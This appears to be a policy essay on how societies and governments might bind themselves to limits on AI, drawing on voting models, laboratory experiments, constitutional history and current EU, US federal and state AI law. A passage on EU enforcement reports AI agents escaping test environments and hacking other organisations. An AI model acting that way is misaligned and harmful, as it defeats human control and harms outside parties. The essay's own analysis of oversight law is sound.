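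Voters can also escape a cycle by keeping some plans off the ballot. Suppose a trade reform costs everyone 7 at the start and lasts up to two periods. One of three equal groups will gain 16 in each period and the other two will lose 2 each, but nobody knows in advance which group will gain. Over two periods everyone's expected payoff is 1, so all would like to commit to the full reform. Without a commitment, the two losing groups will repeal it after one period, which makes the expected payoff −3, so nobody votes to start. But a majority can also replace a commitment to the full reform with another plan. Two groups can agree to continue the reform only if one of them turns out to be the winner, which raises their own expected payoff to about 1.7, and further deals like this lead back to no reform. If the ballot admits only plans that treat all three groups alike, the full reform wins.

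A limit on AI written in general terms, before people know whether they will gain or lose from the technology, would have a similar advantage. At that stage they also know less about the dangers, so they may agree more easily but choose a worse rule.

Even when one voter's preferences decide the outcome and no cycle arises, that voter may choose the wrong amount of binding. *The Political Economy of Commitment to Policies* (Delfgaauw and Swank, 2023) models a government that promises a subsidy to citizens who make a socially useful investment. The median voter, whose views lie in the middle, chooses how firmly to bind the government to its promise. If only a minority will invest, the majority will later be tempted to cut the subsidy, so the median voter either commits too strongly or gives up on committing. This could explain why Germany guaranteed prices to renewable energy producers for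 20 years while investors elsewhere complained of unpredictable policy. If a majority invests, it will protect the policy without any binding. The paper's example is the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest, which distorted the housing market but became almost impossible to cut once most households owned their homes.

Their model concerns subsidies, but majorities also form around technologies. If most voters come to rely on AI at work before a strict limit takes effect, they will have a direct interest in loosening it. A limit may not need much legal protection if it comes early and most people arrange their working lives around it.

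### Voters who expect to be tempted

Commitment is most clearly valuable to time-inconsistent voters, but it matters which decisions they make together. In *Collective Self-Control*, Lizzeri and Yariv (2017) study an economy whose only problem is time inconsistency. People can first pay for a commitment that restrains their later consumption, and then they consume. Either decision can be made individually or collectively through politics.

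In the model, welfare is higher when the government makes both the commitment and consumption decisions, or neither, than when it makes only one. If only consumption is decided collectively, nobody commits. The people who most want commitment when later consumption is a private decision may want it least when that decision is public. Whether it is better for the government to make both decisions or neither depends on how time inconsistency varies across the population, according to a summary of the model in Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv (2015), *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters*.

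The finding that nobody commits when only consumption is collective makes intuitive sense, because a person who pays to restrain herself changes her own later choices but hardly affects a national vote. Bisin and colleagues show how such a vote can undo private restraint. To illustrate their model with made-up numbers, suppose each voter has 90 to spend over two periods, and the more she spends in a period, the less she values spending more in it (logarithmic utility). Planning ahead, she would spend 45 in each period. Once the first period arrives, she gives the second period half the weight of the first and would rather spend 60 now and 30 later. She foresees this, so she locks 45 away in advance for the second period.

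A candidate then wins an election by offering everyone what they now want, an immediate transfer of 15, paid for by public debt that later taxes will repay. Voters who expect this lock away more beforehand, which makes them want an even larger transfer. If the law caps the debt at 45 or less, they can still lock away enough to end up with 45 in each period. With a higher cap, even locking away everything is not enough. Bisin and colleagues therefore see a case for constitutional limits on debt, and warn that helping people to restrain themselves privately can backfire if the government will later help them escape those restraints.

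The AI companies' promises resemble the mixed arrangement in which commitment is private and the later decision is political. A company or profession may renounce some uses of AI, and its members may then vote with everyone else for a government that promotes those uses. The comparison is loose because the voters in Lizzeri and Yariv's model restrain their own spending and don't endanger anyone else.

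Both this model and the theorem of Roessler and colleagues also leave out rivals, such as foreign states that might change their plans because of the vote. The theorem further assumes that a commitment, once agreed, is free and perfectly credible, and that everyone knows how every outcome would affect every group. Real voters can be wrong about their interests, and they can change their minds after hearing an argument. Discussion might remove a cycle by bringing preferences closer together, but a real commitment is likely to be weaker than the perfect one, which the theorem shows is already hard to agree on.

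### What groups do in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people restrain themselves when a model of selfish voters predicts that they will not. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the Future*, put people into groups of five, with each group representing one generation. A generation had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another. Members gained nothing by leaving units in the pool.

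The researchers started 20 pools in which each person decided alone how much to take. About 68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, yet of the 18 pools whose games continued to a second generation, only four had survived the first. Two were left for the third generation and none for the fourth. In another 20 pools, the five members voted on how much each should take, and everyone received the median vote. All 20 of these pools lasted as long as their games did.

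A rough calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose cooperative players take exactly 10 units and the rest take 20. When everyone decides alone, one uncooperative player is enough to exhaust the pool. If 68% of people are cooperative, the chance that all five members of a group will be cooperative is only 15%. Under median voting, three cooperative players are enough to preserve the pool, and the chance of having at least three is 81%. Voting also raised the cooperative share to 88%, perhaps because players no longer feared that their sacrifice would be wasted. With that share, the chance of having at least three is about 99%.

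The vote had to bind everyone to protect the pool reliably. In another treatment, the median vote of three members bound only those three, and the other two could take as much as they liked. When Hauser and colleagues simulated long sequences of generations from their players' decisions, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full vote. A limit on AI that leaves out a few capable developers could fail for the same reason, if any one of them can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

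However, no generation in this experiment bound the ones after it. Each voted afresh on its own consumption, and a pool lasted because one cooperative majority followed another. The results are good evidence that a majority can restrain a minority living at the same time, but weak evidence about whether a majority can commit itself in advance, since no group had the chance to repeal a rule that an earlier group had made.

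The original players also knew the exact limit, which nobody knows for AI. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the experiment with 415 online workers and a threshold of 40 units. Some knew the exact figure, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Without voting, groups preserved the pool 17% of the time when they knew the threshold and 23% when they did not. With voting, they preserved it 88% and 85% of the time. This is encouraging, but the true threshold was always 40, the midpoint of the range. Groups that took 40 units without knowing the threshold therefore counted as successes, even though the same decision would have destroyed the pool if the threshold had been 30.

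People can sometimes keep an agreement without an outside authority. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups draw on a shared resource that paid everyone less if they overused it. Some groups could talk but could not enforce what they agreed, some could pay to fine one another but not talk, and some could do both. Talking alone helped considerably, especially when groups could talk again between rounds. Fines without discussion helped much less, because people spent so much on punishing each other. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose their own system of fines did best. Penalties therefore seem to work better when they enforce an agreement people have already reached.

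Who chose the rule also seems to matter. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had small groups play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then vote on whether to fine players who took advantage of a cooperative partner. A computer sometimes made the decision regardless of the vote, which let the researchers compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine. The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. This is discouraging for a society trying to bind itself over decades, because voters who inherit a limit on AI are closer to the players whose fine was imposed by the computer than to those who chose it.

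None of these groups looks much like a state. Ostrom and colleagues studied university students, as did Dal Bó and colleagues, while Hauser and colleagues recruited players online (Harvard Gazette, 2014). Balmford's participants could earn a bonus of at most one dollar, and people may give up 50 cents for strangers more readily than a country gives up military or economic power. States also act through representatives, and Balmford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which elected representatives made groups less cooperative. Hauser and colleagues did compare 128 countries and found that more democratic ones tend to have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, inequality and corruption. But democracies differ from other countries in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that voting was the cause.

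The biggest difference is enforcement. In the voting experiments, the software applied the median vote, and no player could appeal against it, lobby to change it or leave the game with the units already taken. Players therefore had the perfect commitment device that the theory assumes. Inside a country, courts and agencies have to enforce the decision, and a government can put pressure on them or replace them. Between countries, there is usually nobody to enforce it. The voting experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people will vote for restraint than about whether a government will keep to it.

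## Which legal devices have held governments to their own rules?

The people with the most power to enforce a government's rules are often the people those rules restrain. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president would ever obey a constitution that stands in the way of a war he and most voters think necessary. Levinson argues that the answer many lawyers would give, that the courts would stop him, doesn't explain why a president who commands an army obeys judges who don't. Hobbes concluded in 1651 that law could not bind a sovereign at all, since "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound".

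### Why powerful people put up with rules

Levinson collects several explanations from economics and political science for why governments keep to their own rules. One is coordination. The loser of an election usually prefers defeat to a civil war, and accepting the official result is the simplest way to avoid one. If a government loses and refuses to leave, the whole public has seen the same published result at the same time, which makes resistance easier to organise. Another is repetition. Two parties that expect to alternate in power may both leave the courts independent, because each will want their protection when it is out of office.

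Rules also gain defenders over time. Parties, lobbyists and lawyers spend years learning to work within an institution, and that effort would be wasted if someone replaced it. Some laws create a group that depends on them, as Social Security did with American pensioners. Others reduce opposition. After a town restricts smoking, some smokers quit and others move away, so a larger share of the remaining residents supports the restriction.

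These mechanisms can preserve policies as well as institutions, and bad ones as easily as good ones. Levinson thinks they generally work better for institutions, because a court or legislature makes many decisions that nobody can predict. A group that loses today may win next year, so it has less reason to attack the institution, whereas a law that forbids one thing has the same losers every year. By this reasoning, a licensing authority that settles many questions about AI might outlast a flat ban on training models above a certain size, but it might also license models that the ban would have stopped.

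Josh Chafetz, another legal scholar, replied that Levinson had left out political morality, and that some people obey a constitution because they think they ought to. This is plausible but hard to test, because people acting from duty usually do the same thing as people acting from self-interest, except in a crisis.

### England after 1688

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. He paid the interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid nothing for years, cut the rate to 8% on its own authority, and repaid the loan only in 1628. The early Stuart kings also dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

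North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the settlement after the revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises credible. A king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and many of the people represented in Parliament were wealthy enough to be lenders. He could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the government also borrowed through the new Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments too, which would have cut off the government's credit.

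Concern for reputation had not restrained earlier kings, because a king who might lose his throne in a war cares little about the terms on which he can borrow in ten years. North and Weingast give two reasons why the new arrangement held. First, Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings and could credibly threaten a third. Second, Parliament granted William III enough tax revenue to fight France, so he had less need to seize money and good reason to keep Parliament's support. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

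Historians dispute how much of this the constitutional changes explain. Gary Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), reports critics' view that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not fall sharply afterwards. Cox still credits constitutional reform, but points to different reforms. North and Weingast's own figures show the government still paying 14% interest five years after the revolution. The government's record of payment seems to have convinced lenders at least as much as the new rules did.

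### Putting a limit in the constitution

Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, usually by requiring a supermajority, a referendum or a delay. It works only while the constitution survives, and most constitutions are short-lived. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years, and the paper's abstract puts the mean at 17 years. Constitutions last longer in rich democracies. Brian Christopher Jones calculated a mean of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada.

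*Are constitutions like marriage*, an I-CONnect excerpt from the same three scholars' later book, shows that a constitution's risk of death peaks at about age fifteen and then declines. Levinson's suggestion that constitutions gain defenders over time would explain the decline. But the average risk would also decline if weak constitutions died first, leaving the strong ones.

Elkins and colleagues explain these deaths with a model of a leader who wants to exceed a constitutional limit, often because of a war or another crisis. If she expects others to resist, she may give up. Otherwise she can amend or reinterpret the constitution, or she can replace or suspend it. The easier it is to amend, the less reason she has to discard it. Norway's constitution of 1814 fits this pattern. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton attributed its long life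 to how easily Norwegians can change it, although parliament has to wait until after the next election to vote on a proposed amendment. (Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published their paper.)

This finding gives little reason to expect any particular limit to last, because flexibility preserves a constitution by allowing its contents to change.

Austria has kept a constitutional ban on nuclear power. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up the finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary law the next month. The plant's owners maintained it until 1985 in the hope of a reversal, and the Chernobyl disaster a year later ended most of the remaining support. Parliament wrote the ban into the constitution only in 1999, by a unanimous vote, and lifting it now takes a two-thirds majority.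 Therefore, no government that wanted to build reactors has tested the clause. The ban is also easy to keep, because Austria gets more than half its electricity from hydropower and can import electricity, some of it nuclear, from its neighbours.

Germany's debt brake plainly restrained a government that wanted to spend more. In 2009 a two-thirds majority in each house amended the constitution to limit the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit after adjusting for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament could suspend the limit in an emergency and did so during the pandemic. When the government later tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, the Constitutional Court stopped it in November 2023. The governing coalition broke up a year later in a dispute over the budget.

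Germany loosened its debt brake, the constitutional limit on borrowing, in March 2025. Friedrich Merz, whose party had campaigned on keeping the brake, won the election in February and then sought to amend it. Parties outside the political centre would have enough seats in the new parliament to block an amendment, so he had the outgoing parliament vote before the new one met. The amendment exempted most defence spending from the brake and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects. Merz followed the amendment procedure exactly, so the change did not breach the constitution.

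That amendment's defence exemption responded to Russia's war in Ukraine and to doubts about American protection, so it is mostly a case of rivalry. The infrastructure fund looks more like temptation, unless the original limit was too strict, as many economists had argued for years. A constitutional limit on AI would probably face both rivalry and temptation.

### Special voting rules

Without amending a constitution, a legislature can also require an unusually large majority for a particular decision, but an ordinary majority can usually repeal the requirement.

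Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 took away the prime minister's power to choose the date of an election. It helped hold together a two-party coalition whose smaller member feared that the larger would call an election whenever the polls looked good. Under the Act, an early election required the votes of two thirds of all MPs, or 434, unless the government had lost a vote of confidence. In September and October 2019, Boris Johnson asked for an early election three times and fell short each time. The day after the third attempt, MPs passed a bill that needed only a simple majority and set an election for 12 December regardless of the Act. Parliament repealed the Act in 2022.

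Johnson's bill passed by 438 votes to 20, enough to satisfy the old rule, because Labour had by then agreed to an election. But the earlier Act had restrained him for eight weeks, during which the opposition secured the delay to Brexit that it wanted before any election. Although the Act protected the date of the election, its drafters had no way to stop later legislation from overriding it.

The US Senate's filibuster has lasted longer, although its legal protection is equally weak. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, but a simple majority can abolish this rule, and did so for nominations in 2013 and 2017. In autumn 2025 President Trump urged Republican senators to abolish it for legislation as well, and they refused. According to Levinson, repeated dealings between the parties may sustain the filibuster, since each expects to be in the minority again. Johnson's party had no similar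 reason to protect a rule that mostly inconvenienced governments.

### Independent agencies

A government can delegate a decision to a body that it cannot easily overrule. Central banks are the best-studied example. A government that sets interest rates itself will be tempted to create the surprise inflation that Kydland and Prescott described. An independent central bank's governors typically serve long fixed terms, and politicians can dismiss them only for specified reasons.

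In a 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year, while New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged about 8%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to come without slower growth or higher unemployment. The economist Adam Posen disputed that independence was the cause, arguing instead that a politically powerful financial sector, which dislikes inflation, produces both an independent central bank and low inflation. Low inflation can also come before independence. Britain, for instance, had already brought inflation down to about 3% when it made the Bank of England independent in 1997.

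Turkey provides some evidence that central bank independence matters in itself. President Erdoğan, who held that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut rates while prices were rising, and annual inflation reached 85% in October 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere that year, but few countries had inflation close to that rate. The president had become powerful enough to bypass Turkey's law on central bank independence, which had not changed enough to explain the difference.

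On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided two cases on the dismissal of agency heads. One concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a protection the Court had upheld in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025, Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court ruled six to three that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. Slaughter had pointed out that Congress relied on the old precedent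 when it designed these agencies, but the majority did not consider this a reason to keep it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at dozens of other agencies as legally precarious after the ruling. In the Court's view, an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding regulations, judges cases or sues private parties. A national AI regulator would almost certainly need to do some of these things, so Congress probably cannot protect its leaders from dismissal in the usual way. Congress could still require a quorum, or votes from both parties, before the agency acts. These rules would make it harder for a president to use the regulator to roll back an existing limit, but they would also make it slower to impose a new one.

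The ruling also removes the agencies' protections but leaves their powers in place. Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have granted so much power without the protections, and Gorsuch noted that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take it back. A legislature that creates an AI regulator could guard against this by writing that the regulator's powers lapse if a court strikes down its independence, but then nobody would enforce the limit.

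In the other case, however, the Court left Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), in office because Trump had not given her the notice and hearing that the Federal Reserve Act requires (Mayer Brown, 2026). The vote was five to four. Trump had spent months pressing the Fed to cut interest rates, and had threatened to fire Cook and the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025). He then tried to dismiss Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which Mueller (2026), in *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*, describes as unproven.

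The Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception because of its distinct history, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. Levinson's account suggests a practical difference, although the rulings are not based on it. If a president took control of interest rates, investors would react within minutes and households would soon notice in their mortgage payments. Few people would notice a change of control at the FTC so quickly. An AI regulator would probably be more like the FTC in this respect, since relaxing a safety rule may have no visible effect for years.

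### Watchdogs

Some statutes leave the decision with the government but appoint an independent body to report on it. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to set limits on emissions for five-year periods, about twelve years ahead. The Climate Change Committee advises on the limits and reports to Parliament every year on progress. The government faces no fine if it misses a target, but it risks embarrassment and lawsuits. The lawsuits have had some effect. In 2022 the High Court found the government's plan too vague to satisfy the Act, and in 2024 it rejected the replacement.

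Britain met its first three limits, which covered 2008 to 2022. The financial crisis and the decline of coal made this easier, so it is hard to know how much the Act contributed. The political agreement behind the Act has since weakened. The Conservatives supported it in 2008, when they were in opposition, and tightened its long-term target in 2019, when they were in government, but in October 2025 they promised to repeal it.

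In *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Oren Perez acknowledges that a government could weaken the British committee or its New Zealand counterpart by cutting its budget or refusing to appoint members. He expects this to hurt the government politically because the public respects these bodies. He may be right, but the damage can be small. When Hungary's Fiscal Council criticised the new government's budget in 2010, the governing party eliminated the council's staff, and it won the next election comfortably. New Zealand's climate commission recommended a stricter methane target in 2024. A year later the government announced a weaker one, a decision that the commission's advice had made more visible but had not prevented.

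### Concrete and code

Because a later government can change most laws, Perez proposes that societies sometimes bind themselves through physical infrastructure or software instead. If a mayor slows traffic by lowering the speed limit, the next mayor can raise it again, but removing speed bumps would mean digging them up. Perez draws the same contrast between New York's rules requiring schools to teach music and an Australian town's decision to build a conservatorium.

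Dismantling equipment can strongly bind later governments, as Germany's nuclear reactors show. The country closed its last three in April 2023. Merz's party had opposed the closure, but by the time he became chancellor two years later, the operators were dismantling the plants, and restarting them would have been slow and expensive. Schelling's example of the island relied on the same principle. Dismantling works less well for AI, because the data centres that train frontier models also run ordinary services, so a society that removed them would lose much more than the dangerous use.

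Perez's discussion of software starts with stickK, a website where people pledge money that they forfeit if they miss a goal. He imagines a stricter version in which sensors verify the result and the contract executes automatically and cannot be cancelled. A government could in principle write a limit on AI into such code.

But people still have to keep running the code. In June 2016 an attacker took about $50 million in cryptocurrency from The DAO, an investment fund run by supposedly unchangeable code on the Ethereum network. Within five weeks, most of the network's users had switched to an altered version of the software that returned the money. They had good reason to switch, but the episode shows that Levinson's question applies to code as well as to courts, because a rule holds only while enough people prefer to keep using the system that contains it.

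Perez concedes that binding of this kind can be too rigid. It can trap people in a bad arrangement, preserve undemocratic institutions or automate a bias, and officials and judges find a program harder to correct than a statute. He therefore wants stricter deliberation before anyone adopts such a device, and a release mechanism built into it. But the release mechanism brings back the original difficulty. If the current government controls it, the device adds little to an ordinary law, and if a court or a supermajority controls it, the device is only as reliable as they are.

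### Rules that someone tried to break

The age of a rule is poor evidence that it binds anyone. Suppose a rule has no restraining force, and each year there is a 2% chance that a powerful government wants to remove it and does so. About two thirds of such rules would survive for 20 years (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Anyone who studied only the survivors might admire their design, even though they lasted only because no powerful government had wanted to remove them. Austria's constitutional ban may belong in this group, and so may many AI statutes, which are too recent to have faced much pressure.

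Better evidence comes from rules that a government tried to escape and could not, at least for a while, such as the debt brake in 2023, the Fixed-term Parliaments Act in the autumn of 2019 and the Federal Reserve's protections in 2025 and 2026. In each case the government needed the cooperation of people outside its control, such as judges or opposition MPs, who had their own reasons to refuse. A breach was also easy to see because it depended on simple facts, such as whether Johnson had 434 votes or Cook had received a hearing. In England, the people who would have lost money if the government broke its promise also had votes in the body that could stop it.

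A limit on AI would lack some of these advantages. The people who would profit from lifting it are few, rich and aware of what they stand to gain. The limit's benefits, by contrast, are spread thinly over everyone and consist of avoiding disasters that might never have happened anyway. Its supporters might therefore need to create a group with a direct stake in keeping it. Levinson notes that tradable emission permits do this for climate policy, because firms that own permits want the system to continue. Auditors and insurers whose business depends on AI safety rules could play a similar role, though they would also have a reason to defend rules that no longer served a purpose.

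England also had an advantage that a country limiting its AI development probably would not have. Binding itself to repay its debts let it borrow enough to fight France, so keeping the promise strengthened it against its main rival. A government that keeps a limit on AI may believe that each year of compliance weakens it.

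## How hard is it for governments to undo the AI laws they have passed?

Most AI laws are too new for a government to have tried hard to escape them. But the United States revoked its first national rules for frontier models after less than fifteen months, and the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act six days before that part would have applied. How firmly such a rule binds a government depends on who can undo it, by what procedure and how quickly, and on whether people who object can do more than complain.

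### The European Union's bans

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in all 27 EU member states. Article 5 bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and most software that infers employees' emotions at work. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, lists ten banned practices and a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Some of the bans apply to governments as well as companies, including those on scoring by public authorities and the limits on live facial recognition by the police. But the Act exempts AI used for military, defence and national security purposes, where governments may be most tempted to do what it bans.

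To lift a ban, the EU has to pass a new law, which only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose. The elected Parliament and the Council must then both approve it. Approval in the Council normally requires the votes of at least 15 national governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government that regrets the restrictions on facial recognition can't repeal them through national law. The bans therefore bind a member state more strongly than a national statute would, unless it is willing to leave the EU.

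The Commission can change other parts of the Act by itself, through what EU law calls delegated acts. The list of provisions it can change this way, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), includes the catalogue of high-risk uses and the amount of training compute (10²⁵ operations) above which the Act presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm. The list does not include Article 5. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt them. Article 112 also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the bans need amending. The Commission has adopted its first report of this kind, but the report is only advisory.

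### The deadline that moved

Regulation 2026/1744 is the AI part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated this part from the rest and hurried it through so it would take effect before 2 August 2026, when most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to start applying. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal.

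The high-risk rules impose duties such as risk management and human oversight on AI used in areas like hiring, education and policing. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The practical reason given in the regulation is that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. This is a fair reason, although the EU caused the problem by fixing the date before it had the standards.

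Even so, the delay does the kind of harm that Kydland and Prescott described. Companies that prepared early spent money that others saved by waiting, and both groups will remember this when they decide how seriously to take the new deadline of December 2027.

Some effects of the delay will also outlast it. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers indefinitely without meeting the rules. Moving the deadline exempted more systems and gave developers a reason to release their products before the new date.

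The same regulation added two bans to Article 5, on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe connects the first ban, on "nudification", with the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Parliament and the Council could have weakened Article 5 instead, by the same procedure and with the same majorities they used to delay the high-risk rules. The difference was political, because thousands of businesses would have had to comply with the high-risk rules, while few people will publicly defend nudification.

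### Powers that the Commission need not use

The Commission can also undo a rule by not enforcing it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Article 93 lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model but can't force it to act.

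The first test of these powers concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

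Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. Stanciuc's article gives the opposing argument, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption does apply, the EU has little power over a model until someone puts it on the market, which may be too late for the most dangerous ones. The Commission could also adopt this narrow reading of the Act to avoid a quarrel with Washington, which would loosen the EU's rules without a vote.

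### Executive orders and bills in Washington

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party had promised the repeal during the campaign, so revoking it was not temptation in Strotz's sense. Biden's administration had tried to bind its successor with an order that the successor could revoke with a signature, without approval from anyone outside the White House.

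Trump's own Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, is just as easy to revoke and requires less. Developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The order also rules out compulsory licences. Companies were already submitting models for voluntary federal testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order places no formal obligations on developers but asks whether officials will use the review to pressure them.

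Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the administration intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The United States can therefore restrain AI companies without a statute, but these restraints last only as long as officials want them to. Without a published rule, outsiders can't easily tell when the government has abandoned them.

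A federal statute would be harder to undo, because repeal normally needs both houses of Congress, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The same requirements make a statute hard to pass. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, was still in a House committee on 30 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse.

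The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The companies' duty would last until Congress repealed it, but the department would not be obliged to use its power, and the president can dismiss its head at will. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared.

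The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October after the company had circulated it in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court requirement would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would make limits slower to impose without making them slower to lift. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this point was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

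### State laws and the power above them

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI models, and in each state the legislature can repeal the law by an ordinary majority with the governor's agreement. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A California law is harder to undo if voters pass it by ballot initiative, because the legislature can then generally amend it only with their consent, unless the initiative allows otherwise. SB 53 lacks this protection because the legislature passed it.

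Its greater weakness is that Congress can override it, however firmly the state has bound itself. Several attempts to do so have failed or stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would override state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

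The House draft became the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead keep any state law more protective than the federal one, but she had not published matching bill text by the end of the month. Under the original wording, a weak federal law would cancel three stronger state laws, and a later Congress could then weaken the federal law further. Under Trahan's outline, states that wanted more protection could keep it even if Congress repealed the federal rules.

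The state legislators who wrote the three laws do not seem to think they are enough. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that outsiders could verify. The legislators expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act.

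### A legal duty to keep one's own promise

SB 53 requires the largest developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but sets no safety standard of its own. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters because outsiders would rarely know that a company had ignored its plan.

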